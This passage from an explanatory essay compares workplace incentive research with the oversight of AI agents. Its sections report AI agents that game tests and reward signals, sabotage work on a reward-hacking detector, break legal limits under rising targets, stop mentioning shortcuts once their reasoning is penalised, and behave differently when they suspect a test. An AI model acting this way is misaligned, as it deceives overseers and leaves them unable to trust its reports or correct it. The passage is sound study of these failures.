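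The main comparison used one model, deepseek-chat, and one invented firm. Voroshilov designed the controls, scored the breaches alone and sells advice on AI governance. The comparison between the two sets of instructions is still persuasive because everything else stayed the same. It also counts against the reassuring explanation that the agent emailed the wrong people because it couldn't tell who was eligible, since the same model could tell when its instructions included one more sentence.

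### When the overseer fears defiance

On this evidence, a retailer that responded to worries about defiant agents by telling them to follow every manager's instruction without argument would worsen the more common failure, which is obeying too readily. The agent that enters new bank details to clear a complaint by six o'clock needs a reason to refuse the shift manager, and an order to obey managers removes that reason.

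Making agents ignore people during a run would be equally unwise, because the overseer has to be able to correct or stop them. The instructions therefore need to distinguish who may direct the work from who may change its limits. The retailer could write: "Do not change bank details. Only the fraud team can make an exception. If this means that you will miss a deadline, pass the case to them and tell the customer." The last sentence matters because the toner agents failed most often when they had no lawful way to meet the deadline. The account system should also block the change, since agents don't always follow even clear instructions.

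Written limits of this kind suit both delegated autonomy and direct control, and they protect the agent from whoever is giving it orders at the time. Closer supervision during a run could add to the risk if it means more messages from rushed managers, but this is a guess, because none of these experiments compared runs with many interventions to runs with few.

The retailer also has to test the model it uses under the pressures its own managers create. The same sentence about a small fine had no effect on five models but caused another to break the rule in two thirds of runs. Switching to a cheaper model could therefore bring back a failure the firm thought it had fixed, even if the instructions stayed the same.

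## Gaming the measures

An agent that gives in too readily to a manager's deadline may pursue a numerical target just as readily. Suppose the retailer judges its agents by the share of complaints they close within an hour. An agent can raise that share by solving problems faster, or by marking complaints as closed while customers are still waiting for their money. The second method is gaming, which means raising a score without achieving what it is meant to track. Gaming doesn't require resentment or any other feeling, so software can do it as well as people.

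### Rewarding one thing and hoping for another

The management scholar Steven Kerr collected examples in a 1975 essay, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. Universities hoped for good teaching but promoted professors mainly for research. Orphanages existed to find homes for children, but a director's budget and standing depended on how many children lived there, so directors had a reason to make adoption difficult. In Kerr's examples, people respond sensibly to rewards that others chose badly.

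Goodhart's law is a more general version. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, trace it to the British government's failure to control inflation through targets for the money supply. The economist Charles Goodhart concluded that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it for control, because people change their conduct when they know how their figures will be used. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more weight an indicator carries in decisions, the more pressure people feel to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the work it is supposed to monitor.

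In one of Campbell's examples, superiors judged some American police departments by the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could then get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some he hadn't committed, and his confessions raised the solution rate. Soviet nail factories made the largest nails they could when planners measured output by weight, and the smallest when planners measured it by the number of nails.

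### Two tasks and one pool of effort

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out how strong an incentive should be when an employer can measure only part of a job. Their example is teaching, where a test can measure basic skills but not higher-order thinking.

Let *t*₁ be the worker's effort on the measured task and *t*₂ the effort on the unmeasured one. The employer sees *x* = *t*₁ + *ε*, where *ε* is random error with variance *σ*², and pays a fixed sum plus a bonus of *α* for each unit of *x*. The work is worth *B*(*t*₁, *t*₂) to the employer, and the worker's cost of effort is *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂). Subscripts on *B* and *C* show the effect of a little more effort, so *B*₁ is the value of one more unit on the measured task and *C*₁ is its cost. *C*₁₂ shows how much harder each task becomes when the worker does more of the other.

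The worker adds effort to each task until the last unit costs as much as it pays:

*C*₁ = *α* and *C*₂ = 0.

The second equation assumes that people do some unmeasured work without a bonus, because they like it or take pride in it. Suppose the employer raises *α* and the worker puts one more unit of effort into the measured task. If the tasks compete, that makes the unmeasured task more tiring, and the worker cuts it by *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ units to keep *C*₂ at zero. The employer therefore gains *B*₁ and loses *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂. A worker who dislikes risk, to a degree *r*, also needs compensation for a bonus that depends partly on luck. Choosing *α* to make employer and worker together as well off as possible gives

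*α* = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *rσ*²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)).

Most discussions of bonuses focus on the denominator, which makes the best bonus smaller when the measure is noisy or the worker is cautious. The new idea is in the numerator, which lowers the best bonus as the neglected task becomes more valuable or competes more closely for effort. This happens even when the first task is measured perfectly, and the best bonus can be negative.

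Suppose the retailer employs a human clerk who spends *t*₁ hours a week closing complaints, which the firm can count exactly, and *t*₂ hours finding out what caused them, which it can't. Each task is worthless without the other, and a week's work is worth 1.5*t*₁*t*₂ dollars. Her cost of effort is ½*t*₁² + ½*t*₂² + ½*t*₁*t*₂ − 18(*t*₁ + *t*₂), where the last term is her satisfaction in working. If her pay rises by *α* dollars for each hour she spends closing complaints, she does best by choosing *t*₁ = 12 + 4*α*/3 and *t*₂ = 12 − 2*α*/3.

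| Bonus per hour of closing | Hours closing | Hours on causes | Value of the work | Added burden on the clerk | Value less burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 12 | 12 | $216 | $0 | $216 |
| $3 | 16 | 10 | $240 | $6 | $234 |
| $6 | 20 | 8 | $240 | $24 | $216 |
| $9 | 24 | 6 | $216 | $54 | $162 |
| $12 | 28 | 4 | $168 | $96 | $72 |

The last column leaves out the bonus because it only moves money from the firm to the clerk. The best bonus is $3. At that point, one more hour of closing is worth $15 but displaces half an hour on causes, which is worth $12, so the net gain is $3, the same as the bonus. A bonus of $6 does no better than none, and larger ones do harm. With no bonus, an extra hour of closing is worth $18. An employer who looked only at that figure and set the bonus at $18 would get 36 hours of closing, no time on causes, and a week's work worth nothing.

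The clerk holds no grudge at any amount in the table. She likes the work as much at $12 as at $3, and does whatever pays more.

If the two tasks draw on exactly the same effort, even a tiny bonus for the measured one leads the worker to put all of their effort into it. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is then best when the unmeasured task is essential, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. They suggest this is why contracts for home repairs seldom reward finishing on time, since a builder in a hurry would skimp on care and advice that the owner can't easily measure. They also show that employers have tools other than pay, such as giving the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another, or forbidding activities that compete with the unmeasured work.

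The result depends on workers doing some unmeasured work without an incentive. Where people would otherwise do very little, as in the Indian schools that paid teachers by days attended, there is less unmeasured work for a strong incentive to displace.

### Waiting times in English hospitals

From 2001 the British government published a star rating for each English health-service organisation, combining about 50 kinds of target into a single score. Managers with poor results risked being publicly shamed and fired. Bevan and Hood call this system "targets and terror", and describe both what improved and how people gamed the figures.

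Reported performance improved quickly. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments, and by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did, although more people were using them. Some ambulance services had been reaching only 40% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. After a 75% target began to count towards the ratings, the worst service managed nearly 70%. In March 2003 almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited over a year for planned hospital treatment, compared with 10% of those waiting in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings.

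Some of the reported improvement came from altered records. Investigators found that staff in a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Nine hospital organisations had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patients' records. Hospitals also changed the care itself. They cancelled operations and brought in extra staff for the period when inspectors measured emergency waits. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until they were sure of seeing them within four hours of arrival. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

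Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the improvement was real, because nobody audited the figures systematically. Patient surveys give a rough idea. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients left within four hours, but only 77% of patients said they had. The official figure was therefore too high, but the patients' figure had risen from 69% two years earlier, so waits probably did become shorter.

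Most of the people responsible weren't hostile to the health service. Bevan and Hood describe "reactive gamers", who broadly share the aims of those in charge but play the system when they have a reason and an opportunity. They also suspect that targets turn honest managers into reactive gamers, as those managers learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. Treating these managers more warmly would not have removed that disadvantage if the government still ranked them on the same figures.

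### How training strengthens an exploit

In AI systems, gaming the score or test used for training or grading is called reward hacking. Suppose a developer is training a model to repair software and gives it a high score whenever its repair passes a set of automatic tests. Training then goes roughly like this:

1. The model makes many attempts at the same repair, which differ partly by chance.
2. A program runs the tests and scores each attempt.
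3. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights so that the steps in high-scoring attempts become more likely.
4. The adjusted model makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

Most attempts try to repair the fault. If an attempt happens to pass the test by interfering with it, or by producing the expected output without doing the work, it gets the same score as a real repair. Step 3 uses no information about the developer's purpose except the score, so it strengthens both kinds of attempt.

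An exploit can spread quickly during training. Suppose honest attempts pass 20% of the time, an exploit always passes, and one attempt in a thousand uses it. If each round made each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its average score, the odds of an exploit would multiply by five every round. Its share would rise from 0.1% to 0.5%, then 2.4%, 11%, 38% and 76%. Real training moves in smaller steps and uses more complex formulas, but it still favors the exploit. The exploit spreads faster when honest attempts pass less often. If only 1% of them passed, it would make up 91% of attempts after two rounds. An exploit cannot spread if the model never tries it, which is why developers search for weaknesses in their tests before training begins.

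A model can also game a test during a single task, with its weights fixed. If it is told to make the tests pass and can read the test program, it may work out that changing the test program is easier than fixing the fault in the code. Habits from training make this more likely, but a model can find a new exploit without having been rewarded for it before.

### How often models do it

How often a model games its score depends heavily on the task. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had done so in 39 of 128 runs (about 30%) on a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs (less than 1%) on a wider set of software tasks. A likely reason is that o3 could see the scoring program in the research tasks. When METR asked o3 afterwards whether such behaviour fitted the user's intentions, it said no all ten times, so misunderstanding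 those intentions can't fully explain the behaviour.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions. An honest model could only fail or report the conflict, so any pass meant the model had cheated. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one version. On another, it cheated in most attempts, but here, too, the agent did better when its instructions gave it an honest alternative. Stricter instructions that told it to stop if the tests were wrong cut its cheating to about one in a hundred attempts.

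Developers have made some progress. Claude Opus 4 wrote code just to satisfy particular tests 67% less often than Claude Sonnet 3.7, according to the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with the model in May 2025. Developers have since replaced all these models, and a rate measured for one model on one set of tasks is a poor guide to the rate for other models or tasks. Even one model's rate can change with its circumstances, as Gemma's did after repeated rejections.

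### When cheating on tests spreads

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that reward hacking could change a model's conduct well beyond the tests. They gave a model documents describing ways to exploit programming tests, then trained it on real programming exercises that they knew to be exploitable. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At about the same point in training, it began to misbehave in unrelated tests. When they asked it to work on a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. Ordinary safety training afterwards made it behave well in conversation but left much of the misconduct in agent tasks.

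The researchers then changed a line in the instructions the model saw during training, so that exploiting the tests counted as acceptable. The model still exploited the tests in almost every run, but the wider misconduct fell by 75% to 90%.

When the developer stopped treating the gaming as forbidden, the model behaved better elsewhere, much as Theory Y would predict for an employee. Somebody who favours delegated autonomy could take this as support, but permission did not reduce the gaming itself. The developer also did not loosen its supervision, since the same program scored the same exercises.

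The researchers' explanation is that permission changes what the model learns from cheating. Without permission, each successful exploit is an example of breaking the rules to get a reward, so training also strengthens any other traits in the model that go with being a rule-breaker. When the instructions allow the exploit, the model is instead trained on an example of staying within them. This fits the persona explanation, except that training makes the character last. It also resembles the finding that human workers respond to what a rule means as well as what it requires.

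An experiment could separate the effect of permission from the effect of trust. One group of models would train with a sentence permitting the exploit, and another with a sentence expressing general confidence in the model without mentioning the exploit. If both sentences reduced the spread, trust might explain part of the effect. If only explicit permission reduced it, the effect would seem to depend on whether the model was breaking a rule.

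The result is of little use to overseers outside training. If a retailer told its deployed agents they were free to exploit the closure figure, it would get false closures. A developer that fixed its tests so that exploits scored nothing would prevent both the cheating and what the model learns from it.

### Targets that lawful work can't reach

A firm can push agents towards misconduct without training them, by giving them a target and then raising it. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) ran agents based on eight models through simulated jobs of 30 periods each, with memory carried over between periods. In one job the agent managed a fund and was allowed to put only a limited share of it into a single risky asset. In another it set wages and was not allowed to go below the legal minimum of 2,320 yuan a month. The target rose every ten periods. A matching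 set of agents did the same jobs with the target fixed at its first level.

| Periods | Decisions over the fund's limit | Wages below the legal minimum | Violations in either job with a fixed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11–20 | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 21–30 | 84.0% | 43.8% | 0% |

The violations began when no lawful decision could meet the target. In the wage job, that happened in the last ten periods, when the cost target fell to 2,200 yuan. Five of the eight models then paid illegal wages. Qwen3-Max did so every time, while GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-5 never did. In the fund job, seven models went from perfect compliance to violations in at least 90% of decisions as soon as the target rose, so an overseer watching for a gradual increase would have had no warning.

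The comparison with fixed-target agents is good evidence that the rising target caused the violations, but it doesn't show that every rising target will have the same effect. In a third job, which involved prices on an online platform, raising the target made no difference to seven of the eight models. The rates also leave out decisions in which the agent took no action, so an agent that often held back could still have a high rate.

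Ling and colleagues also compared targets with open requests to break a rule, using separate one-off decisions. All eight models kept to the fund's limit when a user asked outright for a breach. Given only a target for returns, GPT-5.4-mini broke the limit in 92% of cases and a small Qwen model in 94%. This resembles the earlier finding that agents resist open orders better than ordinary business pressure, but the minimum wage test gave the opposite result. GPT-5.4 never broke the minimum wage under a cost target alone, but did so in 44% of the cases where it acted on a user's request. A firm therefore has to test its agents against both targets and open requests.

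Before raising a target, an overseer can check whether agents could still meet it lawfully. If the retailer demands that agents close 98% of complaints within an hour, but one in ten needs a reply from the warehouse that doesn't arrive until the next day, agents can comply only by closing some complaints falsely. The instructions should let an agent report that it can't meet the target, and the firm shouldn't count the report as a failure.

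### Checks that benefit somebody else

Some of the most useful work an agent does in a fleet helps another agent. For example, an agent that handles refunds might notice a wrong address that will cause trouble only for the agent arranging delivery. Economists speak of moral hazard when people take too little care because others can't see what they do and bear much of the loss. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, published in July 2026, Malenfant built a game to look for moral hazard in AI agents.

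Each of two agents has to choose an option for its own case, and one attractive option is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can discover which, by paying a fee to check. If it checks, it also gives up a reward of 0.35 for answering a question of its own. In one version a program played the partner, so that a check always brought the team a bonus worth 1 in total. An agent that keeps a share *α* of the bonus therefore gains by checking only if

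*α* > 0.35 + *k*,

where *k* is the fee. With a fee of 0.10, an agent gains if it keeps more than 45% of the bonus. The team gains from the check however the two agents divide the bonus.

GPT-5.6 Sol followed its private interest almost exactly. It never checked when its share was 5 points below the break-even point, and always checked when its share was 5 points above it. Nemotron-3 Ultra was nearly as precise. Claude Opus 4.8 also switched to checking close to the break-even point on average, but it checked in 46% of the decisions where checking left it worse off. Anthropic's Fable 5 checked in 98% of such decisions, although it understood the payoffs perfectly.

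These agents had private payoffs in the game, and some pursued them at the team's expense while others put the partner's safety first. Even Fable's apparent generosity depended on the setting. In the full game with two live agents, it checked only about 6% of the time when the fee was 0.15. An overseer who gives each agent its own score may therefore create a conflict of interest.

In a further experiment, an automatic method rewrote the agents' instructions over many rounds, keeping the versions that raised the overall score and leaving the models' weights unchanged. For Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, the team's success rate rose from 22% to 100%, while the share of cases in which agents checked fell from 51% to 0.3%. The new instructions relied on a pattern in the game. The option with the highest stated value was always the unsafe one, so agents could avoid it without checking anything.

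Malenfant then broke the pattern in two ways. When the unsafe option no longer depended on stated value, teams with the new instructions succeeded 12.5% of the time, compared with 89% for teams with the original instructions. When the lowest-valued option was the unsafe one, teams with the new instructions never succeeded, while those with the original instructions always did. This resembles Goodhart's law on a small scale, since the pattern that had produced a perfect score was useless once conditions changed. Many firms adjust their agents' instructions similarly, keeping whatever wording scores best on recent cases.

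An agent rewarded simply for checking could earn the reward without using what it finds. One small model, Gemma-2-2B, checked in 78% of cases but passed on useful information in just 9%. Malenfant proposes training agents on sets of cases that look identical but have different right answers, and giving credit for a check only when it improves the later decision. Both Muse Spark and Opus 4.8 then checked, warned their partners and chose correctly even when the pattern changed. The method requires knowing the right answer to every case, which is easier for a developer designing a game than for a retailer handling complaints.

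### Optimisation without a grievance

Distorted measures are much more likely than lost goodwill to have a real analogue in AI agents. People game a measure only when someone cares about the score, the score doesn't fully capture its purpose, and there is a way to raise the score without serving that purpose. All three conditions can hold for an agent. Training adjusts the agent's weights to favour whatever brings a higher score, which takes the place of the clerk's bonus. During a run, a target in the instructions can play the same role.

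The distortion still has different sources in the clerk and the model. The clerk neglects one task because her effort is limited and she prefers to spend it where it pays. A model in training may take up an exploit without having any preference, even if the exploit saves no effort. An overseer also can't rely on the pride in unmeasured work that keeps *t*₂ above zero in the multitask model. An agent's good conduct comes from earlier training, and further training on a narrow score can erode it.

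*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that designers should use economists' tools for dealing with employees whose knowledge and aims differ from their employer's. It bases much of its case on evidence that models can acquire goals of their own, such as avoiding replacement. The tools are useful even if models have no such goals. Muse Spark's instructions stopped calling for checks because a search for higher scores had found a shortcut, and this explanation doesn't assume that the model wanted to avoid the work.

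Kinder supervision would not reduce gaming, because a friendlier tone doesn't change which attempts score well. Delegating more may increase the risk, since it often means judging agents by results and letting them choose the method, which gives them more ways to produce a good score. Prescribing every step removes some of those ways, but if a firm scores agents on following the steps, they can game that score too.

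To apply the multitask model more directly, the retailer could show the closure rate on the overseer's screen and leave it out of the agents' instructions, so that a person learns about delays but no agent works towards the number. If it does give agents a target, it could count a complaint as closed only when the customer hasn't written again within a week. Agents could still game that target by making it hard to write back, so the firm would also need to phone a few of the customers who haven't written back and ask whether they got their money.

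## Behaviour that changes when it is watched

An overseer who doesn't trust the closure figure can watch the work itself. The retailer's staff could read what its agents do at each step and, with many models, the reasoning an agent writes before acting. But people often behave differently when they know somebody is watching, and some AI models now do too.

Observation can lead to better conduct, staged conduct or concealment. When a manager sits down beside a clerk, the clerk may check each address more carefully, which helps the customer, at least while the manager is there. She may stage her conduct by reading out the whole official script, which she normally skips, and go back to skipping it once the manager leaves. Or she may conceal a mistaken refund by leaving it out of her notes. Staging and concealment mislead the manager, who may keep a useless script because everybody appears to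 follow it.

### Curtains in a phone factory

*The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) studied a Chinese factory where 14,000 people made mobile phones on open floors the length of several football fields. Managers could see every line, and coloured hats marked each person's role. Three Chinese-born students took jobs on the lines, and only three senior managers knew who they were. The students recorded about 800 hours of observation in their first month.

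Their colleagues soon taught them two ways of doing each job, the official method for when a manager or customer came into view and a faster one for the rest of the time. For example, the rules required workers to put bar-code stickers on circuit boards one at a time and scan them afterwards. When nobody was looking, workers scanned the stickers while they were still on the roll and then stuck them on with one hand, which one student judged at least four times as fast. Output on a line therefore fell when managers supervised it. The open floor made the faster methods easier to hide, because workers could see a manager coming from far away.

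The workers earned a flat rate for each shift, so they weren't protecting a piece rate as Frederick Taylor's men had been. They left the suggestion boxes empty, and told the students that explaining a better method took time, that engineers wanted data the workers didn't have, and that they could "get in trouble" for doing things differently.

The workers hid breaches of the rules as well as improvements. Some cut the fingertips off their protective gloves. One line had 17 people at 13 stations meant for one person each, and supervisors led extra workers away before important visits. A supervisor wrote 240 on the production board every hour, apparently without looking at the count. Workers said that none of this harmed quality or safety, but they were not neutral judges.

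Bernstein then hung curtains around four lines and compared them with 28 open ones over five months. Managers could no longer watch the curtained workers, but the factory still counted their output. Output on the curtained lines rose by 10% to 15%. Bernstein argues that this happened because workers could use their faster methods all the time, try new ones, and solve problems without stopping to perform for visitors.

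Four lines in one factory are a small sample, and the workers may have tried harder because the curtains made them feel special. That would be a Hawthorne effect, in which people improve because someone is studying them. But five months is a long time for such an effect to last, and the original evidence for it is weaker than its reputation.

### The lights at Hawthorne

Levitt and List (2011), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, tracked down the data from the 1920s lighting experiments at the Hawthorne works. Nobody had formally analysed the data before, and most people thought they were lost. Levitt and List concluded that the remarkable patterns in earlier accounts were "entirely fictional". In the usual story, output rose whenever the researchers changed the lighting, even when they dimmed it.

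Part of the mistake came from the timing of the measurements. According to the Wilson Quarterly (2011), the researchers changed the lights on Sundays, when the factory was closed, and measured the result on Mondays. Workers produced more on Mondays whether or not there was an experiment.

Levitt and List did find weaker signs of an effect. According to extracts quoted in *The Hawthorne Effect Revisited* (Organizations and Markets, 2009), output tended to be higher while experiments were under way, and it responded more to the researchers' changes in lighting than to natural ones. Studies of other workplaces offer better evidence that being watched improves conduct. Bernstein's later review, *Making Transparency Transparent*, cites several in which making work widely visible, not just to the boss, motivated people. Being watched can therefore improve work, but Hawthorne gives little reason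 to expect a large improvement from watching alone.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers read it for signs of trouble. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, a form of reward hacking, was accidentally applied to this written reasoning. The run was not part of any released model.

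*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training with a penalty on the model's reasoning, words associated with hacking became 61% rarer in that reasoning, while signs of hacking in its finished solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty was probably the cause.

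If shortcuts increased in proportion to the signs of them in the solutions, then 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. The number the model mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Counting suspicious words would have shown a large improvement even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

The mechanism requires only a score. In this invented example, an honest attempt succeeds one time in five and a shortcut always succeeds. Success earns 1 point, and the penalty is 1 point.

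| Kind of attempt | Average score with no penalty | With a penalty for mentioning a shortcut | With a penalty for every shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Shortcut that the model mentions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut that the model doesn't mention | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Training makes high-scoring attempts more common. If a model is penalised for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning, taking a shortcut without mentioning it scores best, so the model can learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them. Reasoning that mentions no shortcuts is then much weaker evidence of honest work than it was before the penalty, because training has favoured such reasoning in both honest and dishonest attempts.

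The production board at the phone factory had stopped being useful for a similar reason. Managers came over to complain when it showed less than the target, so it always showed the target.

### Watching without penalising

If a developer reads an agent's reasoning but leaves it out of the score, a shortcut scores the same whether or not the agent mentions it, so training doesn't directly favour leaving shortcuts unmentioned. The developer can still use what it reads to find and fix the weakness in the test that made the shortcut possible, so that the shortcut no longer scores.

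This protects the reasoning as evidence but doesn't make it fully reliable. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) had already found that written reasoning sometimes leaves out what drove the answer. A developer can also influence the reasoning unintentionally. If it trains ten versions of a model and keeps the one whose reasoning looks cleanest, it selects for clean reasoning just as a penalty would.

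Penalising the conduct instead, as in the last column of the table, works only as well as the developer can detect it. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses training in which an agent earns a reward for completing a mission and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose the mission is worth *R*, breaking the rule raises the chance of success by *d*, the monitor catches a violation with probability *q*, and the penalty is *P*. Breaking the rule then scores better on average when

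*dR* > *qP*.

If an agent earns 10 points for completing a mission, and a violation raises its chance of success from 40% to 90%, the violation adds 5 points to its expected reward. With a penalty of 20 points and a monitor that catches one violation in five, the expected penalty is only 4 points, so training reinforces the violation. Raising the penalty to 30 makes the expected penalty 6 points, so training discourages the violation. But violations that the monitor misses keep their full reward, so training can also make those more common. If the monitor then catches only one in ten, the expected penalty falls to 3 points and training reinforces violations again.

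The developer would see fewer alarms whether the agent had stopped breaking the rule or the monitor had stopped detecting violations. Baum argues that more training can therefore make an agent less safe. Baum also argues that the same pressures can favour motivated reasoning, even when nobody scores the reasoning, so that a model argues its way to a convenient conclusion. Baum analyses incentives and does not measure how often this happens, but the argument is a good reason to check agents in ways that training hasn't used, such as phoning customers.

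After deployment, the retailer can act more freely on what it reads in an agent's reasoning. If the reasoning shows that the agent has confused two orders, a clerk can block the refund without training the model to leave such reasoning out, because the weights don't change. This no longer holds if the developer later trains the model on the retailer's records and treats every blocked run as a failure.

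The curtain experiment can't show whether people would also be more open with a manager who only watched. At the phone factory, managers could see an unofficial method and reprimand the worker for using it, and the curtains prevented both. To separate the two effects, Bernstein would have needed a third group of production lines where managers could watch but had promised not to correct anyone.

### When a model suspects a test

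A model can also change its behaviour when observed, without any change to its weights, if something in its context suggests that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it has become common. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored. In the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

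Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low in its own assessment, Help Net Security reported in November 2026. But the model said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected a test, and Anthropic said this made its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Switching to Chinese models doesn't avoid the problem, as Chow (2026) reported in June in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that their evaluation awareness had risen within months from almost nothing to near the American level.

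An overseer can learn much less from a test when the agent suspects it is being tested. If an agent breaks no rules in 1,000 independent test runs, the usual 95% upper limit on its true violation rate is about 0.3%. But suppose the agent suspected a test in 960 of those runs and behaves differently when it does. Then only the other 40 runs are good evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and 40 clean runs are compatible with a violation rate of up to 7%. This estimate is pessimistic, because a model may consider the possibility of a test without believing it or changing its behaviour.

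Some models seem to change their behaviour more than others when they suspect they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two Claude models in an environment with a tempting shortcut. Adding a sentence saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took a shortcut from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results, from a couple of days' work, very tentative.

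*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) reports a gap in the opposite direction. The study compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved its results in opposite directions.

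The two findings may be compatible. The sentence that affected Fable 5.2 announced both that there was a test and that it measured behaviour. A model that correctly guesses a test's purpose can do what the testers hope to see, but one that mistakes it for a test of persistence may ignore a warning. An overseer therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that agents always behave a little worse in real work than in tests. Hsu and Arnesen propose measuring the gap directly by comparing test results with decisions from real use.

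### Habit or intention

The phone workers knew who was coming and what that person would object to, and they hid their methods so they could keep using them. An AI agent's behaviour would be comparable only if the agent could tell what its overseer will see and had a goal that an honest record would obstruct. Google's training run provides evidence of neither. Attempts that happened not to mention the shortcut scored better, so training made them more common. This could teach the model to leave out the shortcut without giving it any purpose for doing so.

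Selection by training and intention don't exclude each other, because training could also favour a model that does try to hide things. Several kinds of evidence would help to tell a mere habit from an intention:

- **How the behaviour arose.** Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way of measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. If the difference in scores accounts for the whole rise in silence, there is no need to assume an intention. Silence that spread where it earned nothing would need another explanation.
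- **How it responds to a new observer.** A simple habit would continue whether or not anyone was going to read the reasoning. Training might also produce a habit tied to familiar signs of monitoring, so researchers would need a kind of observer that never appeared in training. An agent that worked out what this observer could see, and left out only what would frustrate its current goal, would look much more like the phone workers.
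- **What happens inside the model.** Researchers could look for internal activity that represents the observer just before the model leaves something out. If suppressing that activity made the model mention its shortcuts again, the thought of being observed would be part of the cause.

Fable 5.2's response to one added sentence meets part of this standard, since its behaviour changed with information about observation. This doesn't show that the model was trying to deceive anyone. It may have treated the sentence as a hint about what the task required, as a student might on learning that an exam gives marks for showing the working.

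In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, written for METR, Rein (2026) says that current systems still seem relatively bad at concealment, and that the traces they left in reasoning and logs made recent incidents much easier to notice. Rein expects misbehaviour to become harder to notice and wants firms to protect their recording systems as carefully as other critical security software.

The argument for giving the factory's workers privacy doesn't apply well to agents. The workers hid good methods because explaining them took effort and could get them into trouble, whereas an agent can describe a better method in a few lines and has no job to lose. The retailer therefore risks little by logging everything its agents do, as long as nobody uses the logs to score them. If an agent admits in its notes that it closed a complaint before the customer was paid, the retailer should reopen the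 complaint and correct the instructions, without marking the agent down for admitting it.

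## Workgroups and agent groups that set their own rules

Workgroups often make their own rules, and the best-known rule limits how much anyone produces. At the phone factory, for example, new workers learned from colleagues which methods to use and when to hide them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had intended to keep apart also formed a group with its own rules.

### The Bank Wiring Room

In November 1931, researchers at the Hawthorne Works put 14 men in a separate room with an observer. Nine wired banks of terminals for telephone exchanges, three soldered the connections and two inspected the work. Fritz Roethlisberger and William Dickson described the study in *Management and the Worker* (1939). The company based the men's pay partly on the group's output, so everyone gained when anyone worked faster.

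The wiremen nevertheless kept to their own idea of a proper day's work, which was two finished units. On one common type, that meant about 6,600 connections, while the company's target was 7,312. They mocked anyone who went faster and sometimes hit him hard on the upper arm, which they called "binging". They also disapproved of men who did too little or told a supervisor anything that could hurt a colleague. Ability did not explain who produced most, since the slowest wireman came first in an intelligence test and third in dexterity.

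The men said that higher output would lead the company to cut the rate or lay people off, although none of them had experienced this. Their fear was still understandable during the Depression, and the study ended in May 1932 because there was too little work.

### Roy's machine shop

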